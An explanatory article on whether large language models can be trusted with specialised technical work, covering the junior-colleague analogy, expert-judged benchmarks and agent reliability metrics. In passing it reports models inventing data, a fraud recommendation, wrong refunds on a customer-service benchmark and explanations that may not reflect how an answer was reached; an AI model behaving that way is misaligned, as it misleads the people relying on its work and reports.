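# How far large language models can be trusted with technical work, and when experts must review it

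## What it means to treat a model as a junior colleague

A large language model is a general-purpose AI system that learns from very large amounts of text and answers requests in words or code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Given some text, the model computes which fragment is likely to come next, appends it, and repeats. Developers then train it further, on examples and on feedback about its answers, to make those answers useful. An agent is a language model with tools. Software lets the model run commands, open files, search the web or start a simulation, and returns the results to it as more text. This process repeats for many steps, sometimes for hours, before a person looks at any of the work.

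Agents have led people to hand over whole jobs instead of asking questions, such as analysing measurements, porting a program, or deriving a formula and writing it up. Much of this is specialised technical work, meaning work that takes training in a field to do and usually the same training to judge. A domain expert is someone with that training, who can tell whether a result is right and why. This expertise is limited to the field, so a particle physicist who checks a bridge design is a layperson for that task.

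Anyone who delegates technical work to a model needs some idea of what they are delegating to, and people usually think of a junior colleague, such as an intern, a new engineer or a graduate student. This comparison guides decisions such as how much to explain beforehand and how closely to read the results. If it is misleading, people will explain and check the wrong things.

### From brief to use

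Suppose a civil engineer asks an agent to work out whether a culvert will carry a fifty-year flood. The task passes through six stages.

1. Brief: the engineer states the question, the rainfall records and design standard to use, and the form the answer should take.
2. Work: the agent gathers data, writes code, runs it, and tries something else when a step fails.
3. Self-check: the agent tests its own result, for instance by computing the flow a second way.
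4. Report: the agent hands over the deliverable (the finished product, here a short calculation note) with an account of how it got there.
5. Review: the engineer, or another expert, checks the work before anyone relies on it.
6. Use: a contractor orders the pipe.

In practice, these steps don't always happen in order. The engineer may look in halfway, find that the agent used the wrong rainfall station, and send the work back. Supervision is everything she does, from picking the task and briefing the agent to redirecting it and checking the result. Review is only the checking. A task briefed in two lines may take an afternoon to review, and a person can spend hours rewording requests and asking for nicer plots without reviewing anything. The "stakes" of a task are how much harm a missed error would do once the work is in use.

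### Interns, graduate students and new employees

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, gave an early version of the comparison in 2023 in *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He advised readers to sort their tasks into those to keep, those to delegate and then check, those to do jointly with the AI, and a very small group to hand over without checking. He admitted that he ran Python programs the AI wrote although he did not know Python, which puts those programs in the unchecked group. In a footnote he called the analogy very loose and said nobody should treat human interns this way. Microsoft passed the advice on to business readers in *Why one expert says AI is like the world's greatest intern*.

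Mollick himself dropped the intern analogy in November 2024. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted on his blog, Mollick argued that the analogy led people to use AI in very constrained ways, since the newest models were probably much better than any intern "but also weirder". He suggested thinking of AI instead as an endlessly patient new coworker who forgets everything between conversations and whose real abilities are unclear.

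The comparison to a graduate student comes from mathematics. Terence Tao tried o1, then OpenAI's newest model, in September 2024 and found that with a lot of hints it could reach a correct and well-written solution, though it did not produce the key ideas. He said it was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026), the company's account of a conference talk, Tao thought AI saved more time than it wasted in mathematics and theoretical physics, though he still regarded models as assistants, not peers. That same month, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, in *Vibe physics*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at the level of a second-year graduate student. His essay appeared on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and ends by recommending a subscription. The physicist Douglas Natelson,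 in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), remarked that Schwartz was not exactly unbiased.

Anthropic compares Claude to a new employee. *Be clear & direct*, an earlier guide for users, described the employee as smart but without any context beyond what the user spells out. In the current guide, *Prompting best practices*, the employee is "brilliant" but lacks context on the user's norms and workflows. Both guides advise users to explain more. Anthropic suggests showing the brief to a colleague who knows little about the task, because a brief that confuses the colleague will confuse Claude too.

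All these versions claim that the model is capable, that it needs direction from someone who knows the field, and that this person is responsible for the result. Schwartz makes all three claims in one essay, where he calls Claude impressively capable, says he needed domain expertise to evaluate its accuracy, and takes full responsibility for the paper. But some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a model could reach the point where it no longer needs direction on some kind of calculation, and the person who signs the calculation could still be liable for it.

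"Direction" also means something different in each case. The new employee lacks local knowledge, such as which file format the team uses or what the client dislikes, and any insider can supply that in the brief. The graduate student lacks judgement about the subject, and only an expert can make up for that, mostly by reading the work. Someone who thinks of the model as the new employee will respond to a bad result by writing a better brief, which will not help much if the model has used the wrong physics.

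The comparison is weakest on responsibility, because a human junior carries some of it. Kretz and Steinhagen, scientists at the GSI accelerator laboratory in Darmstadt, point out in *Your AI Coding Assistant Is Not a "Junior Developer"* (2026) that a junior answers to peers, institutions and professional norms. With a coding assistant, the human operator bears all the accountability.

### Where the comparison breaks down

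The most obvious difference between a model and a junior colleague is speed. Schwartz noted that no graduate student would have handed him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect. Junior colleagues work slowly enough for a supervisor to keep up with reading what they produce. In his essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI becomes reasonably good at research mathematics. He expects that proofs would then accumulate faster than people can verify them and overwhelm a refereeing system that runs on volunteers.

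Models have also read far more than any junior colleague, across every field. This is an advantage, but it makes confident talk a poor guide to experience. When a new engineer talks confidently about turbine blades, the listener can reasonably infer that she has worked on them, but cannot infer the same about a model. In *Can AI Make the Team?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kartik Talamadupula of Wand Synthesis AI wrote that models sound intelligent on any topic until an expert on that topic listens and finds that they lack depth.

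By default, a model resembles Mollick's forgetful coworker because it starts each session with only the text it receives. A careful user can change this by having an agent keep notes in files and read them back before the next step, as Schwartz did. Anthropic's guidance for recent models now covers memory systems.

A model does not learn from notes or corrections the way a junior colleague can. Within a session, a correction adds text for the model to take into account but leaves its internal parameters unchanged. In an interview with The Atlantic, which the UCLA Faculty Association reprinted as *Tao on AI* (2024), Tao described telling a model that its approach did not work. It apologised and perhaps changed course for a while, but sometimes returned to what it had tried before. He said he had more patience with graduate students because even one who fails completely can learn from the failure.

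Models improve quickly, but the improvement comes with new releases, regardless of what a particular supervisor taught the old model. The supervisor's knowledge of the old model's weak spots may not apply to the new one, so she may have to learn them again every few months, which an adviser does not have to do with a student. Anthropic tells users to treat a prompting technique that names one model as measured on that model, and to test it again before applying it to another.

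For review, the most important difference between a model and a junior colleague is how much polish indicates about quality. A reviewer can treat a clumsy draft from a student as a warning and a clean one as modest evidence of care. Tao argues that this inference fails for generative AI, which optimises for output that looks satisfactory and not for the quality that such an appearance normally indicates. He also notes that human proofs keep some "natural friction" where the author found the work hard, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, which help the reader see where to slow down. A model's proof may present routine and difficult steps as equally easy. Tao is mainly concerned there with how mathematicians learn from proofs, but the point also applies to finding mistakes. In OpenAI's account, he says directly that polished arguments can hide the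 weak step.

Kretz and Steinhagen add that a junior's errors tend to come from inexperience, so a reviewer can guess where they will be. A model's errors include fluent fabrications in places that are hard to predict. Asking a model to explain its work also helps less than asking a colleague, who can usually say what she was trying to do and will usually be honest about it. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, warned in Communications of the ACM that the explanations AI gives may not reflect how it reached its answer.

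### Student, tool or superior

People who still think of the model as a student despite all this emphasize coaching. Justin Skycak, in *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior*, finds models often helpful at the start of a project, for compiling ideas, and at the end, for implementing what someone has fully specified. The work in between is turning ideas into a specification, and much of the knowledge it requires is not public. Without steady correction, he says, the junior may believe the project went well when the product does not solve the problem. His claim that 99 per cent of senior work lies in that gap is rhetorical, but his argument does not depend on the figure, because somebody has to supply any unpublished know-how that a model has not encountered and cannot work out.

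Etzioni rejects the colleague metaphor altogether, calling it a mistake to speak of AI as a partner. He wants people to treat it as a powerful tool and weigh its input carefully. Kretz and Steinhagen agree, and worry mainly about trust. People give a junior colleague patience and the benefit of the doubt because they expect the junior to improve. Doing the same for a partly reliable machine leads operators to stop monitoring it, a failure that automation researchers have described for decades in aviation and process control. Kretz and Steinhagen concede that the metaphor is partly right, since a model's work, like a junior's, varies in quality and benefits from review.

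They go further and say that statistical pattern synthesis cannot create anything genuinely new. That has become hard to defend. In a controlled trial Tao reports, expert referees passed at least one AI solution to seven of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. The case for calling a model a tool does not depend on the claim that it cannot create anything new. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define an "agentic tool" as a system that pursues the goals people specify, with some autonomy in how it operates. The definition does not presuppose human-like intentions or moral responsibility. They coin "linguistic pareidolia" for the habit of perceiving a mind behind fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, but they do not hold that every psychological description of an AI system is wrong. They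 ask people to keep observed performance separate from claims about what lies behind it. A reviewer can therefore measure how often a model's beam calculations are wrong without deciding whether it understands beams.

Others think "junior" is already out of date for some tasks. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin still saw AI in December 2025 mostly as a help with writing and transcribing. By August 2026 he said the best models were better than he was at some tasks. Schwartz expects AI models to surpass human intelligence within five years. He based this on the growth in the number of model parameters, according to Chua (2026) in *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*, but parameter count measures size and is a poor stand-in for intelligence. Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself at the same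 session, replied that asking good questions is the essence of physics and that so far only people can do it. Both men thought AI might learn to ask such questions within a decade.

If a model is better than an expert at a task, the expert's corrections can make the result worse. Etzioni has seen doctors give AI's decisions too little weight and people in the legal system give them too much. Communications of the ACM cites a study from the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. That average covers many kinds of task, so a supervisor can't use it to decide which of her own corrections to hold back.

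The remaining objection is that the comparison is unfair to juniors. The developer Johan Maes complains in *Mama, ooh, I am not AI* that it undervalues what they bring, above all their growth and deepening understanding. Natelson points out that university research exists to educate people as well as to answer questions, and one of his readers accused Schwartz of seeing students as a "paper machine". Kretz and Steinhagen think the metaphor wrongly credits machines with understanding and reduces juniors to their output.

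The routine work that people now hand to models is the work on which juniors used to become experts. Kretz and Steinhagen argue that someone who spends three days finding out why a simulation silently diverges learns things that no write-up can teach, including a suspicion of answers that only look right. Reviewers of AI work need that suspicion, and a field whose juniors no longer develop it will run short of people who can check the models' output. Kretz and Steinhagen would still let juniors use the tools, but would have them work without the assistant for the first few weeks of a project, so that they form their own idea of the problem before seeing a model's.

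## How much technical work models finish to a professional standard

A shortage of such people would matter less the more often a model's work is good enough to use as it stands. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, such as exam questions with one right answer or programs that must pass a set of tests. A few use jobs that professionals have done, and people judge the model's work as a client or colleague would.

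### Paid freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their earlier work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project consists of a brief, its accompanying files, and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours. The projects include architecture, computer-aided design, data analysis and web apps, but also logos, animation and music, so the overall score is only a rough guide to how well models do specialised technical work.

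An agent gets the brief and the files and works alone. Three evaluators, who are either subject experts or workers trained for the job, then compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. The team first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy it and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

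In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. Many of the failures were basic. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 judgements and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent supplied eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew a house whose appearance changed between views, or floor plans that did not match the client's sketches.

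Agents succeeded on only a few projects, mostly audio and image work such as creating sound effects for a retro video game, separating vocals from accompaniment, and designing advertisements and logos. They also did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially in architecture, games and web development, where checking the work means looking at it or using it.

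By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early news stories, such as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), gave 16.1%, but that figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing.

Better working conditions, as well as better models, probably contributed to the rise since October 2025. In the July round, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor when it needed one, and a desktop with over 30 professional applications. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word processed.

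The July failures that the Center chose to show look quite different from the corrupt files of 2025. When a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a stone of another shape, Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but the ring's prongs were crude and rounded when viewed closely. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was untextured and malformed. The Center says that a client would have accepted none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it displayed. Three chosen examples don't measure how often models fail, but they suggest that failures are becoming harder to spot at a glance.

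In November 2026, Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, more than double that of Fable 5.1. That is about 99 of the 240 projects. A client would still have reason to send back the other 141 or so.

| Published | Model or agent | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
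| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The index leaves out some common kinds of work, including projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and back-end software, which evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser. In the 2025 study, evaluators spent 11.4 minutes on average judging whether a project was complete. That is long enough to notice a truncated video, but perhaps not a wrong assumption in a later tab of a spreadsheet. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success to catch mistaken acceptances. They also expected evaluators to agree less as AI work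 became more complex, and suggested addressing this with more experienced evaluators and more time.

### Office tasks from 44 occupations

Experts have judged models much more favourably on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The occupations include mechanical engineering, software development, accounting, law and nursing. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

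For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and reference files, then ranked unlabelled deliverables from models and a human professional. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, far longer than a judgement on the Remote Labor Index. Some clues to the source remained, since Claude's deliverables were often in the first person and Grok's occasionally included its name.

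In 2025, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. By the time Patwardhan and colleagues presented an updated *GDPval* poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, the best model's figure had risen to roughly 74% and several models were above 50%.

Models score much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which consists of freelance projects. In October 2025 experts preferred GPT-5's work to the human's outright in 39% of GDPval comparisons, while the same model completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. The gap probably has more to do with the kind of work than with its length. GDPval tasks are shorter, but success on the freelance projects does not fall as the human's working time rises. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models can produce by writing text and code. Many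 of the freelance projects end in an animation or a 3D model, which the agent has to make in design software and check by looking at the result. To judge which score applies to her own tasks, an engineer can start with the type of deliverable.

Patwardhan and colleagues also sorted the experts' reasons for preferring the human's work. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to supply promised files, ignored the reference data, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of its formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, though these errors were not the most common reason for rejection. An expert comparing two documents may well notice a missing file before noticing a wrong figure.

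A second group of experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's and considered about half of it usable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic cases, about 3%, were harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In the remaining 23% of ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first and thought the model's version was better.

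Some of GPT-5's losses were easy to prevent. More than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares, and the model visually inspected its deliverables in only 15% of cases. The researchers then wrote a longer prompt instructing it to convert each page to an image and check it before submitting. Inspections rose to 97%, the black squares disappeared, and experts preferred GPT-5's work five percentage points more often. However, the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%.

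GDPval is also easier for models than a real workplace. Someone has already put everything the model needs to know into the request, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the requests. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that practitioners use without writing it down), proprietary software or conversations with other people. A 74% score therefore applies to well-described jobs that one person can finish alone at a computer, while much technical work starts with a vaguer request.

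### Code that a maintainer would merge

Software is the easiest technical work to mark automatically, so it is a good place to see what such marking misses. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The model writes a change to the code, and the change counts as solving the issue if it passes a set of tests. In a real project, a maintainer (a programmer responsible for the code) would also read the change and decide whether to merge it.

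METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 changes by AI models, along with some human-written changes that the projects had once merged. The maintainers did not know which were which. Even after METR adjusted for their strictness, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Their maintainer scores also rose more slowly than their test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this evidence is weak because the difference shrank and lost statistical significance when METR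 kept only the models that had led the field at release.

Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or did not fix the reported problem despite passing every test. METR had asked the maintainers not to count missing tests against a change, which made the review more lenient than usual. But the models were also at a disadvantage, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the proportion may be quite different for models from late 2026.

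Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed its FrontierCode benchmark to score code by the standard of a project's maintainers. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and wrote down what they would require of a change. Some criteria are "blockers", which a maintainer would insist on before merging, and others concern finer points such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns a weighted share of the points. During the test, programs check most of the criteria and a language model applies those that call for a judgement about quality, without a maintainer reading the code.

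One of the tasks asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, but the change failed because if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of a long warning would go to the new destination. A test that checks only the output would not catch this.

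Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the second version, which has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. This version emphasises what a competent engineer would infer without being told. For example, when a request reports a bug in one piece of code and a neighbouring piece has the same bug, the model should fix both. Scores fell, and weaker models lost the most. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

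Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the highest result in Anthropic's comparison and well above the 32.4% of Fable 5.1. The share of its changes that cleared every blocker, and that a maintainer would therefore merge, must be at least 49.1% and is probably somewhat higher, because changes that clear the blockers can still lose points on the finer criteria. A maintainer would still refuse a large minority of the changes, possibly up to half.

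### Why scores fall when an expert judges the whole

A model can earn partial credit on a checklist, but a client or maintainer has to accept or refuse the whole deliverable. If a calculation note has ten requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 60% of the time.

The research group Epoch AI has tried models on the work of its own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. A newer round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capability. None of the six models in it met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2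 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Expert judgement also covers requirements that nobody wrote down. Cognition contrasts its own short requests with a task from another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. That task is to write a faster version of a graph-matching program, and its instructions list which features to leave out, describe the hidden tests, and state how many times faster the program must be. A model can do very well on this task without guessing what a user wants.

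Checklists can miss differences in quality outside software as well. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of knowledge work in Anthropic's table, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon all earned between 61% and 62% of the checklist points. But their Elo ratings, which reflect how often one model beats another head to head, were 1669, 1800 and 1611 respectively. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would win about two in three comparisons with Fable 5.1.

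Some faults are visible only when a person opens the file in the right program. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its overall acceptance rate matched the human one on earlier models. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The Center's explanation is that judging the work requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. To catch the problem with GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, for instance, a judge has to open the 3D project and inspect the geometry.

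Reviewers account for some of the drop. METR's maintainers refused nearly a third of the human changes that their projects had once merged, and GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a model whose work was as good as a professional's would not score 100%. Most of these scores are also for a first submission, without the comments and revisions that a junior colleague would get. The Center for AI Safety found that results improved when a second agent criticised the work and sent it back. An expert who does the same may get usable work more often than the scores suggest, but reviewing it takes her own time.

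## Consistency across attempts and the effect of task length

Review takes an expert's time, so an engineer will want to know which work she can safely use without it. She can't learn this from an average success rate. Suppose two agents each get 60% of a firm's drainage calculations right. The first always gets the culverts right and the pumping stations wrong, while the second has a 60% chance on every calculation, whatever the type. After a few weeks of checking, the engineer can use the first agent's culvert calculations without review and do the pumping stations herself. She has to keep checking everything the second agent does, because nothing about a job indicates whether the agent got it right this time.

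An average also counts every failure equally. If one agent sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder and another sometimes deletes it, both can score 80%. Most benchmarks also test each task with a single wording and every tool working, conditions that rarely hold in an office.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for a better description in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than a success rate. The Princeton group divides the reliability of an agent into four dimensions:

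- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, by a similar route and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness: whether it still succeeds when someone rewords the request, a tool fails or data arrive in another format.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence is a good guide to its success.
- Safety: how often it breaks the rules of the job, and how much harm results.

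To measure consistency of outcome, the researchers run each task several times and note the share of runs that succeed, p. The task then scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

At p = 0.9 a task scores 0.8², or 0.64. At p = 0.5 it scores 0, the lowest possible value, because the next run is equally likely to succeed or fail. The expression comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². In the drainage example, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04, although their success rates are the same.

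A task that the agent always fails also scores 1. That makes sense for a supervisor who wants to know what to expect, but it means that an agent can become less consistent as it improves. If the old model never solved a task and a new one solves it half the time, the score on that task drops from 1 to 0. The measured score also tends to be too high with few runs. With five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average rather than 0.

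Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

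Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The team then gave the agents five rewordings of each request, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats in the data. They measured robustness by dividing the success rate after a change by the success rate before it. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when the requests are reworded would score 0.75.

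Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more. Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but varied the order.

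In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with failed tools and rearranged data, but oddly, some did noticeably worse when the request was only reworded. Rewording had a larger effect on GAIA, where the questions are open-ended, than on the customer service tasks. In customer service only a few actions are possible, so a slight misreading does limited damage, but on an open-ended question it can lead the agent to run a different search. Much technical work is also open-ended, so an engineer who has found that an agent handles one phrasing of a request cannot assume that it will handle her colleague's.

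On τ-bench, recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. Models' stated confidence has also moved closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA it is no better at predicting which tasks they will fail.

The headline finding needs careful interpretation because overall reliability here is an average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency includes the order of the agent's actions and the cost of each run, but an expert who only needs a correct calculation may not mind if the agent opens files in a different order each time. Constant failure also counts as consistent, so the consistency score can stay flat even if a model gets far more tasks right every time. The researchers left safety out of the average because averaging would hide rare disasters.

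They list other limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and neither consists of specialised technical work. The team used only one set of agent software for each benchmark, and a language model judged the safety violations. Where the provider allowed it, they also switched off the randomness in how a model chooses its words, so models may be less consistent in everyday use than they were in these tests.

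Rabanser and colleagues point out that two models with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, so reliability will not necessarily improve as models do. They accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but current models are far from perfect. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for ten ideas for a bridge, for example, does not want the same ten every time.

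Reliability engineers define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say this probability cannot yet be calculated for agents in general, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or what requests an agent will face. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want whoever deploys a system to settle both questions for that system. They would count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and a request for human review as a success when the agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete. They also want the affected parts retested after every change of model, prompt or tool. A record of the agent's results on the engineer's own kind of job is therefore more useful to her than a general score, but only until the next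 update.

### Easy questions with little room for error

Models are also inconsistent on tasks that need no expertise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Each group is based on a question that at least one of five earlier models got wrong at least once in four attempts.

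The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4%. All five models succeeded at least once in every group, so they could answer correctly but did not always do so.

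Most of the drop is expected from repetition alone, because four independent attempts with a 97% success rate would all succeed about 89% of the time. The questions were chosen because models had failed them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They still show how much a supervisor would overestimate reliability by reading 97% as "nearly always" when a job depends on several such answers.

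Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This matters because much technical work involves plots, scanned tables and drawings. If an agent has read a pipe diameter off a drawing, the engineer should check the diameter against the drawing herself, even if the calculation that follows is flawless.

### How errors accumulate over a long task

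The chances of getting each step right multiply over a long task, as they do over the ten requirements of a calculation note. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 independent steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). To do so 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. A small difference in accuracy per step therefore has a large effect on long tasks, though it would be hard to notice in a short test.

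In practice, an error does not always ruin the result, and the steps are not independent. When a program crashes, the agent can read the error message and fix the fault, losing only time. Errors also tend to cluster. If the agent picks the wrong rainfall station at the start, every later figure will be wrong, however carefully the agent calculates it. That run contains dozens of wrong steps, but they all have one cause and spoil only one run. For a given error rate per step, more runs will be free of errors if the errors are concentrated in a few runs.

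Clustering is a drawback when someone runs several agents as a safeguard. If two agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents based on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual error rates greatly underestimates the risk that they all fail.

### Time horizons

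The formula for independent steps therefore predicts poorly how success falls with task length, and it is better to measure the decline. METR has done this since 2025 and publishes the results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that it updates as it tests new models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a given rate, such as 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than the experts on the tasks they complete.

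METR's current collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals to do the task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the rest, it used estimated times. Each model attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as passed or failed.

METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results. For a task that takes a human time t, the predicted chance of success is

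P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, which METR analysed in detail in March 2026, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so 70 minutes is 12 hours multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β), which gives a β of about 0.6. The same formula shows how quickly the permissible length shrinks as a supervisor becomes more demanding:

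| Required success rate | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

Only the first two rows are METR's estimates. The others are extrapolated from its curve, so the 20-second figure is only a rough indication. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If one task in 100 is broken, a perfect model will appear to fail 1% of the time, which is the entire failure rate that a 99% horizon allows.

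The curve is also sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. METR recalculated the horizons for Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The curve became steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 50% horizon alone is therefore not a good basis for choosing a model when dependable work matters.

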